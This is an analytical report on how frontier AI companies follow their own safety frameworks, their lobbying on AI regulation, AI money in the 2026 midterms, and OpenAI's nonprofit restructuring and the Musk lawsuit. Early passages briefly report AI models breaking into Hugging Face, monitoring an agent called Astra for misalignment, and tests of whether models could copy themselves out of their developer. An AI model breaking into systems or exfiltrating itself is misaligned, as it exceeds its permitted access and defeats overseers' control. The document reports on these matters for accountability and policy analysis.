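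The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI, which expected to meet its September target for an automated research intern with Astra. Any delay also gave competitors a chance to gain ground. OpenAI acted because Astra might be Critical, without waiting for proof.

OpenAI still did less than the framework's most plainly worded requirement calls for. It stopped only the work that fell short of the new controls and let the rest continue. It can argue that the remaining work didn't have to stop because it had specified adequate controls for it. But it didn't publish a standard for Critical safeguards with the announcement, or say how much work had stopped or for how long. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny because other OpenAI models had broken into the company Hugging Face the month before, so the pause is weaker evidence of how it would act under less scrutiny.

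The new measures included monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent for misalignment, with the ability to interrupt dangerous activity. OpenAI had lacked this sort of protection for GPT-5.3-Codex. The August decision is therefore some evidence that OpenAI's framework can constrain the company, at least once a danger has become hard to deny.

### What independent checking would have settled

In each case, the company wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided whether it had complied. An outsider with the right access could have answered some of the open questions quickly.

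| Release | Open question | What would have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Had Google finished its safety tests before the launch? | A dated copy of the results, lodged with an outsider before release |
| Deep Think update | Which model were customers using from February 12? | An inspector comparing the weights in use with those Google had evaluated |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Did xAI mean the limit to cover coding models? | A reviewer with access to drafts and the power to refuse exemptions |
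| GPT-5.3-Codex | Did the misalignment rule depend on autonomy? | An outside ruling on the wording before the release |
| Astra | How much work stopped, and for how long? | An auditor reading the computing logs |

The questions about the two Google releases are factual, and an inspector could have settled them in days without publishing anything secret. More testing would have done little to settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Nobody had a reliable test of long-range autonomy, and the outsiders who examined the model formed different impressions. OpenAI and its critics disagreed mainly about what a sentence meant, so they needed an arbiter. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released.

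An arbiter or auditor can enforce only the rules the company has. Gallagher warns that if companies write their own standards, auditors will certify compliance with weak ones, and that a company caught breaking a strict rule can write a looser one next time. Auditors of public companies in the United States instead check them against accounting rules written by an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, under the supervision of the securities regulator. Gallagher also reports the opposing view of the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead.

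The xAI case gives each of them some support. A limit of 50 percent on one test of lying is a crude standard, and a better-informed rule might well treat coding models differently. But because the limit was a precise number, outsiders could see within a week that xAI had exceeded it. The companies' more recent rules mostly lack that precision. The Future of Life Institute's panel asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds. Google's April 2026 revision of its framework added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, called that section thin and found that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgment.

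## Positions on regulation

In all of these disputes, the companies wrote their own rules and judged their own compliance. Their executives have often told legislators that governments should take over both jobs. Checking whether they meant it requires comparing the executives' exact proposals with what their companies lobbied for.

### Altman's licensing plan and the European AI Act

Sam Altman made the best-known proposal on May 16, 2023, when he was asked at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing what rules he would write. He called for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Under his proposal, models would also have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether they could copy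 themselves out of the company, and independent experts would audit the results.

The penalties for lying to Congress do little to make such a proposal reliable, since nobody can prove that an opinion about what the law should be is false. Altman also risked little by making the proposal, because he was not endorsing a bill that Congress was about to pass.

Eight months earlier, OpenAI had advised European officials on the draft AI Act, which imposed strict duties on "high risk" systems, including traceability and human oversight. Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain the documents described in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In a seven-page white paper, OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could use it for risky purposes. It recommended dropping an amendment that would have classified a system as high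 risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and permission to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a long official assessment.

The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," an analyst at the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but not of whether its paper caused the changes. Google and Microsoft, both much larger, had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to risky uses rather than on those that build general-purpose systems.

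Perrigo presents this as a company calling for regulation in public and weakening it in private. The contrast is less stark because OpenAI wrote the white paper before Altman's testimony, and the paper was about GPT-3, a far weaker model than those he wanted to license. But the paper also described OpenAI's own precautions at length and suggested that they should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk category, which is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony that outsiders should check. In the same month as the hearing, he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the act. He soon withdrew the threat.

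### SB 1047 and the argument for federal rules

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its final version required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It included the audits from Altman's plan but not the license, which would have been a much greater burden.

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. On August 21, 2024, Jason Kwon, who had answered U.S. senators' questions about computing power three weeks earlier, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He also argued that such rules should come from the federal government rather than a "patchwork of state laws". Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

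Kwon's objection to state rules is reasonable, since a developer can't easily follow fifty different sets, but it implies that OpenAI would welcome similar federal rules. In March 2025, when the Trump administration invited proposals for its AI plan, OpenAI didn't ask for such rules. It instead proposed a "voluntary partnership" and complained of "overly burdensome state laws", according to Fortune (2025). Under this proposal, companies that volunteered their models for federal review could receive preemption, meaning that federal law would override state rules on the security of advanced models. Chris Lehane told reporters that part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal (2025)).

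This is the clearest mismatch in OpenAI's record on regulation. The company opposed a binding state law, arguing that the rules should be federal. Seven months later, it asked the federal government for a voluntary arrangement that would also displace state law.

Altman testified again on May 8, 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior government approval would be. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous" and said he preferred a "light touch" federal framework. Two years earlier, he had proposed a license that depended on passing tests before deployment, which is a form of prior approval. Cruz's question was leading, and licensing a few very powerful systems is different from requiring approval for all of them, but Altman did not draw that distinction in his answer.

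### OpenAI's return to mandatory rules

In 2026, OpenAI moved back toward supporting binding rules, though not steadily. In April it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people can sue developers over disasters, such as those causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the protection would apply only to a company that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had been careless but not reckless could therefore still qualify.

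A month later OpenAI endorsed a different approach in the same state, one that required outside audits. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes Nathan Calvin of Encode, a regular critic of the company, as pleasantly surprised. Lehane called the strategy "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would lobby states to pass matching laws, which Congress could eventually adopt nationwide.

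The company still wanted limits on what states did. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) warned of "policy creep" and wrote that states shouldn't conduct highly technical reviews. Eight weeks later he called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and endorsed four California bills, one of which would designate independent organizations to assess AI risks. He also asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He did not ask for the main proposal in Altman's 2023 plan, an agency that could grant and withdraw licenses.

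In the September post, Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" California's SB 53. While the bill was pending in August 2025, he had written to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That request proposed another way to meet the state's requirements and did not endorse the bill. Lehane's claim is accurate only if supporting a law includes accepting it after it passes.

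The order in which Congress acts could matter as much as what it requires. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed the federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June. It pointed out that Congress could preempt state laws immediately, while the plan's testing methods and qualified assessors don't exist yet and would take years to develop. If Congress preempted state laws in 2027 and the assessors were ready in 2029, developers would face neither state nor federal rules for two years.

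### From penalties after harm to a power to block

In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. It wanted them to remove a planned state agency and most enforcement before any harm had occurred, so that a developer would mainly be liable if a catastrophe happened and its precautions had been unreasonable. The legislators made many of the changes. On August 21, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

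ControlAI says Anthropic lobbied for developers to be fined only after a catastrophe, and against the kind of testing and auditing that the company says governments should create. The first charge fairly describes the July letter. The second omits the August letter, in which Amodei mildly favored a bill that still required annual audits. But that letter was hesitant and would have given a governor little encouragement to sign.

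Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law. The bill required fairly little change from Anthropic, since it mainly required large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and Anthropic had been publishing one for two years. Earlier that year, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had argued publicly against a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years.

Anthropic then called for much stricter rules. In its framework for legislation, Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that large developers publish a risk report every six months and give an outside evaluator access to the unredacted version. It also wanted "a way to block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, a government agency could fine a developer or prohibit further releases if an evaluation was missing, inadequate or alarming. Two years earlier,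 Anthropic had objected to letting regulators take this kind of action before any harm occurred.

Anthropic wrote that Congress "should not preempt state law" unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, in Anthropic's view, preemption should cover only the specific functions that Congress takes over, and obeying federal rules should not by itself protect a company from lawsuits. This position is close to the opposite of OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, which offered preemption in return for voluntary cooperation.

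In July, Anthropic (2026) called the framework "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date". This is doubtful, because Altman's 2023 plan would have required a company to get permission to proceed, while Anthropic presents several options for the power to block, some of which would require the agency to go to court first. However, Altman described his plan in a few sentences, while Anthropic's is detailed enough for legislators to turn into a bill.

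Williams and Freund had argued in March that if only regulation can solve the collective-action problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its commitment to pause, the company should be pushing for stronger rules. They wrote that its efforts "seem to lag behind what its own logic suggests", but acknowledged that the political environment made this hard. Anthropic's Karnofsky had observed that sufficient regulation wasn't looking likely, but a company with Anthropic's influence can change that likelihood to some degree.

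The June framework largely addresses them, but it leaves a large gap because its proposed remedies restrict the deployment of models without stopping a company from training a more powerful one. The commitment to pause had covered both training and deployment. Even if Congress passed the whole framework, developers could keep racing to build models they weren't allowed to release.

The framework proposes a ban on materially misleading statements in required disclosures. That ban would also have given a regulator good reason to ask Anthropic itself about the "factor of 2" sentence in its August risk report.

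### Who paid for the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional elections went through two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't donate to candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million. According to Fortune (2025), it would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Public First, which started a few months later to counter it, supports candidates who favor stricter rules.

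Leading the Future's money came mostly from individuals. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by the end of 2025. They added $25 million by April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, contributed $25 million. The tracker is also the source for the information on Meta's committees, and its figures date from June.

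Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported that Amodei personally gave $1 million in July to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the total from Amodei and five employees at more than $2.2 million.

| Giver | Whose money | Amount | Purpose |
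|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | $40 million | Public education and policy work by the nonprofit Public First Action; not for electing candidates |
| Meta | Company | $65 million in two committees that had been inactive; $1.9 million spent through others | State races in Texas and Illinois, for the money spent |
| Greg Brockman | Personal (executive) | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Personal (investors) | $50 million | Leading the Future |
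| Dario Amodei | Personal (executive) | $1 million | Public First's super PAC |
| Five Anthropic employees | Personal | More than $1.2 million | Public First's super PAC |

Elon Musk gave far more than any of them, at least $276 million between July and October (Shultz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*). But he gave it to help Republicans in general, so the donations reveal little about his views on AI law.

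The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that $21.3 million of this concerned Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress in Manhattan who had written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Fortune (2026) counted $27 million, including $19 million from groups supporting Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. The totals may differ because the two outlets counted different allied groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who said on election night that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either company.

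The industry network then became much more cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, mostly in safe seats, and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) put combined spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs at $250 million. About $170 million of that was cryptocurrency money, leaving roughly $80 million for AI.

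### What records and donations can prove

Lobbying documents are usually better evidence of a company's position than testimony because they are specific. A lobbyist who wants a law changed has to say which clause to change, while a witness can favor "regulation" in general. In its white paper, OpenAI named the amendment it wanted removed, and in a July 2024 letter, Anthropic described the enforcement powers it opposed. Both companies were writing for officials, so they had less reason to seek public approval.

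Donations also cost money, so Brockman's $25 million is stronger evidence than any speech that he cares who writes AI law. The candidates a network opposes show which laws its donors dislike. Lehane lists the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported, yet Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep the act's author out of Congress. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reported that many of the network's backers also despised Wiener for his work on SB 1047 and SB 53, another law Lehane lists.

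The money wasn't OpenAI's, so this contrast doesn't prove that the company's support is insincere. Brockman may disagree with OpenAI's policy team, and Andreessen and Horowitz have other AI investments to protect. Journalists often ignore this distinction. In March, an Axios headline, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), credited the company with victories that its president and several investors had funded. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) combined company and personal gifts in its total of more than $180 million. That figure helps measure the industry's influence, but not whether a company's spending matches its public position. Still, Brockman helps run OpenAI, and his gifts are fair evidence of what one of its most powerful executives wants.

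Restrictions on a gift can also mislead, because a gift that can't be spent on elections could still increase election spending indirectly. Anthropic's terms barred Public First Action from using its $20 million gift to back candidates, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later explained, although Reuters had reported in February that the money would be spent "to back U.S. political candidates". Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a nonprofit of this type must spend less than half its money on elections. By the end of June, the group had raised about $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)), including Anthropic's $20 million. Without Anthropic's gift, it could have spent just under $30 million on elections. The gift raised that limit to just under $40 million, although Transformer notes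 that the group may have to stay well below it.

Official filings also have gaps. American companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. Nonprofits can keep their donors secret. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. According to Bloomberg (2026), the super PACs deny wrongdoing.

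A network's win rate is also poor evidence of its influence or its aims. White found that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Money given to a sure winner buys goodwill, and may be weak evidence that the donor agrees with the candidate. Leading the Future's spending in safe seats last autumn is hard to interpret for the same reason.

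### New evidence, politics or profit

A company might change its position because it learned something, the politics changed, or another position became more profitable, and these explanations lead to different predictions.

| Shift | New evidence predicts | Political change predicts | Commercial interest predicts | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from licensing in 2023 to a light touch in 2025 | Tests that found less danger than expected | A change after the presidency changed hands in January 2025 | Opposition to any bill that would bind OpenAI | Conflicting state laws and competition with China |
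| OpenAI, toward mandatory rules in 2026 | A change soon after alarming results | A change as Congress stalls or voters turn against AI | Support for rules that cost OpenAI little | "The recent jump in capabilities" |
| Anthropic, from penalties after harm in 2024 to a power to block in 2026 | Stricter demands as its models become dangerous | Stricter demands once voters want them | Demands that rivals do what Anthropic already does | Transparency is no longer enough for models this capable |

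New evidence about danger does not explain OpenAI's first shift well. Its models were becoming more capable, and two months after Altman's 2025 testimony the company began treating one of them as High risk in biology. Politics may explain Altman's language in that testimony, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 five months before Donald Trump returned to office. The company's argument about China has some force, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model in January 2025, but that release also came after the letter on SB 1047. Commercial interest fits the whole sequence best, including the European lobbying, though a sincere belief that early rules would be badly written would have led to much the same conduct.

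The second shift probably had more than one cause. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of the jump in capabilities. The timing supports his explanation, since he published it a month after the company had paused some of its work on Astra. But OpenAI had endorsed outside audits in May, before the Astra results, and Politico connects that strategy with the industry's failure to get the federal law it wanted. OpenAI also gave up little by endorsing the four bills in September, because they had all passed the legislature by then. The endorsements could still have mattered, since Newsom could have vetoed the bills, as he did SB 1047.

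Each of the three explanations fits part of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic cited Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, as a reason for its second $20 million donation. But it made the first donation in February, two months before it announced the model, so Mythos can't be the whole explanation. Political convenience doesn't explain 2025 well, because Anthropic supported state rules while the administration and much of the industry were trying to prevent them. Political convenience explains 2026 better, after public opinion had turned. Commercial interest is hard to rule out. Anthropic already publishes risk reports twice a year and has let METR review them, so a law requiring both would cost its competitors more.

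A bill that limited the use of AI to build better AI would help distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on such research, so supporting a strict limit would cost it money in a way that supporting SB 53 did not. For OpenAI, a comparable test would be a bill to create the licensing agency that Altman originally proposed. Brockman's next political donation would also be informative. If he has come to share the company's stated view, he has little reason to keep funding a network that tries to defeat legislators who wrote laws OpenAI says it supports.

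## OpenAI's nonprofit mission and its private records

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its nonprofit status made the founders' private messages public. The messages are more direct evidence of what executives believed than lobbying records or donations, and anyone can now compare them with a decade of OpenAI's announcements about what kind of organization it was.

### A decade of changes to the structure

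Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI on December 11, 2015. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) called itself a nonprofit that aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. It made no promise about how long it would stay a nonprofit, and wrote only that "we believe the goal and the structure are right".

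OpenAI said in the announcement that its donors had committed $1 billion. According to OpenAI (2024), cash donations eventually came to $137 million, so the founders had good reason to look for money elsewhere.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first). It also committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. OpenAI kept its nonprofit structure but loosened its promise of openness because it now expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings and found that in 2018 OpenAI also dropped the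 sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI promised that its mission would come before investors' returns, but added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". It also expected to set lower caps for later investors, and it did. Microsoft's returns were capped at 20 times its 2019 investment and 6 times its 2021 and 2023 investments, although the 2023 cap was to grow by 20 percent a year from January 2025. Ten such increases would take it from $60 billion to about $370 billion.

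Those figures come from a January 2026 court order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*. According to the order, OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company, and the caps totaled more than $250 billion, which the company had to pay out in full before the nonprofit received any of the excess. Neither fact appears in the 2019 announcement. Musk testified that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point", as Fortune (2026) reported.

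OpenAI's tax filings for 2020 and 2021 still described its goal as unconstrained by a need for financial return. But OpenAI said in 2024 that by 2020 it had needed to show its technology could earn revenue in order to raise more capital. The filings described the nonprofit, and the pressure fell on its subsidiary, but the subsidiary employed nearly everyone and did the research, so the old phrase gave a misleading picture of the organization. Willison found that OpenAI changed other wording in the statement in both years and kept this phrase, so it hadn't simply forgotten about the statement.

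In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

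On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but kept its plan to remove the profit caps. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote of the nonprofit's control, "That will not change." He argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many. OpenAI credited "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) more directly attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices.

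OpenAI completed the reorganization that October. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, compares the result with what came before. The table is based mainly on that comparison.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | A minority shareholder's | Appoints and can remove directors; can halt a release on safety grounds |
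| When mission and profit conflict | Mission first | Directors balance them | Mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Nonprofit's main financial claim | Everything above the caps | Shares, reportedly worth $30 billion | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers above |
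| Promise to stop and assist | In the Charter | Not mentioned | In the Charter, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

The nonprofit's new financial claim is better than the old one only if OpenAI does moderately well. If the caps totaled $250 billion and OpenAI eventually returned $300 billion to its owners, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the old rules and would receive $78 billion with a 26 percent share. With the same caps and a $1 trillion return, it would have received $750 billion under the old rules and would receive $260 billion under the new ones. The two arrangements pay the same at about $338 billion, though OpenAI hasn't published the final caps, and higher ones would raise that figure. The warrant would also help the nonprofit if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But the nonprofit gave up the most in the case OpenAI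 described in 2019, when it expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude" more than it owed investors and staff.

The nonprofit's control of the company is harder to assess. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors would also sit on the company's board, so the same people would be on both sides of most disputes between the two. Other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim overlooks the nonprofit board's firing of the chief executive in November 2023, but the chief executive returned within days and most of the directors who had fired him left, which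 supports Weissman's broader point.

Altman's "That will not change" is also less firm than it sounds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's board may give up the special shares that carry its control, though it must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. Officials now oversee the promise, unlike the earlier ones, but OpenAI's directors can still revise it.

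The Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it remains in writing but has little practical effect. California required OpenAI to publish the Charter. In April 2026, however, the company issued new principles that largely replaced its own commitments with suggestions for the whole industry, according to a comparison on the news site index.vn. Altman's recent remarks about AGI make it hard to deny that somebody may build it within two years, but the promise also requires that a rival be ahead and "value-aligned", and OpenAI decides whether those conditions are met.

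### Three documents from the trial

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, left its board in February 2018, and sued in August 2024. He wanted the court to unwind the for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman, and make the defendants, including Microsoft, pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to NPR's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI answered that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to help his own company, xAI.

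The most quoted document is a private note that Brockman wrote on November 6, 2017. Seven weeks earlier, Musk had told his co-founders, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word that he too would like to continue with it. In his November note, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He added, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and wrote that if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie".

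Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called this evidence of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). OpenAI then published a longer extract. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit on terms that included two more board seats for him and a promise not to quit for some time. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) argues that Brockman was explaining why they couldn't honestly accept these terms, and that they never accepted them. Yuan's *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (2026) reports that Brockman told the jury he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

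OpenAI's reading of the "lie" sentence is the better one, that Brockman decided not to say something because it would be untrue. In the extended note, he even drafted a more honest statement, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. Another line in the note is worse for OpenAI, because Brockman predicted that if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He kept telling Musk until January 2018 that OpenAI would "try" its best to remain a nonprofit. That was probably true, since they did try to raise donations, but it left out what he and Sutskever wanted. The public knew even less, because OpenAI was still presenting its nonprofit form as an advantage.

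The second document is an email about what OpenAI's donors knew. In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware and services. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk took the email as evidence that even a future partner saw a conflict with OpenAI's founding promises. But Scott didn't know whether the donors were aware of the plans. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. The judge found no evidence, though, that Altman had told Musk how high the cap was or how much the nonprofit had handed over.

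A restructuring plan from February 2022 got less attention than Brockman's diary but bears more directly on what OpenAI told the public, which was that the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Altman shared the plan with Microsoft, and one of the plan's objectives was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". The risk is of breaking the rule that a charity may not serve private interests, and a company might innocently ask its lawyers how to avoid that. OpenAI also didn't carry out the plan, and its witnesses told the jury that the nonprofit still governs the business.

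The 2022 plan to end nonprofit control came nine months before ChatGPT and almost three years before OpenAI publicly proposed the same change. In 2024, OpenAI said the change was needed because AI had come to require enormous sums. The plan doesn't refute that explanation, since OpenAI already needed capital in 2022, but it shows that the wish to end nonprofit control predated the circumstances the company emphasized. OpenAI's public statement about who controlled it was accurate throughout, but someone relying on that control to last would have wanted to know about the plan.

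### What the court decided

Neither the jury nor the judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI decided whether the company had betrayed its mission. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the time limit as three years. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

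OpenAI's lawyer nevertheless told reporters that the finding confirmed the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*. Musk promised to appeal and said the judge had used the jury as a "fig leaf", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The judge thought there was substantial evidence for the finding, which will make an appeal difficult.

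The finding weakens one of Musk's complaints. If he knew enough to sue before August 2021, OpenAI can't have hidden the main change from him. It doesn't show what employees, smaller donors or the public knew. The jurors also were not asked to decide whether anyone had lied. The judge had allowed fraud claims to proceed in January, partly because of Brockman's notes, but by late April the trial concerned only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as Fortune (2026) reported.

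### The complaint about candor

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with its members. The board gave no public examples, so the public could not assess the charge, which was easy to dismiss when he returned.

The New Yorker supplied examples in April 2026, drawn from reporting by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal memos, including about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material that Sutskever had assembled for the board, and notes by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until 2020. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The reporters conceded that neither collection contained a smoking gun, and many of the incidents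 were small, such as offering two people the same job. Sutskever concluded that such conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

The most serious allegation on this subject concerns the Charter. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that the promise to stop and assist was his first demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, and that Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He says Altman denied that the provision existed, so he read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman told the reporters that he didn't remember this. Three months before the deal, OpenAI had publicly repeated that it would merge with a suitable organization even if its investors got nothing. If Amodei is right, OpenAI gave its largest investor a veto over that promise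 and left the promise on its website. The contract would show whether the provision existed, but not what Altman said about it.

Another allegation that helps explain the board's complaint is that Microsoft made an early version of ChatGPT available in India before finishing a mandatory safety review, and that Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning the release. Tasha McCauley, a director, reportedly learned of it from an employee as she left the meeting. Such an omission matters more at OpenAI than at an ordinary company because the public had only the board's oversight to rely on.

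The article also reports that the inquiry after Altman's return produced oral briefings but no written report. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received the briefings, which a person with direct knowledge called "an absolute, outright lie". The reporters also write that Altman told early recruits OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and that programmers took large pay cuts to work there. OpenAI denied at trial that it had ever made such a promise, but it was responding to Musk's claims. If the recruits' account is accurate, Altman made the promise to people who gave up salary because of it, much as researchers later joined or stayed because of the 20 percent computing pledge.

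Altman disputed some of these accounts and said he didn't recall others. When the reporters asked whether running an AI company required unusual integrity, he first said many businesses could have a huge impact on society. He later wrote, "Yes, it demands a heightened level of integrity". In May he took the stand and rebutted testimony that disparaged his leadership, according to Fortune (2026).

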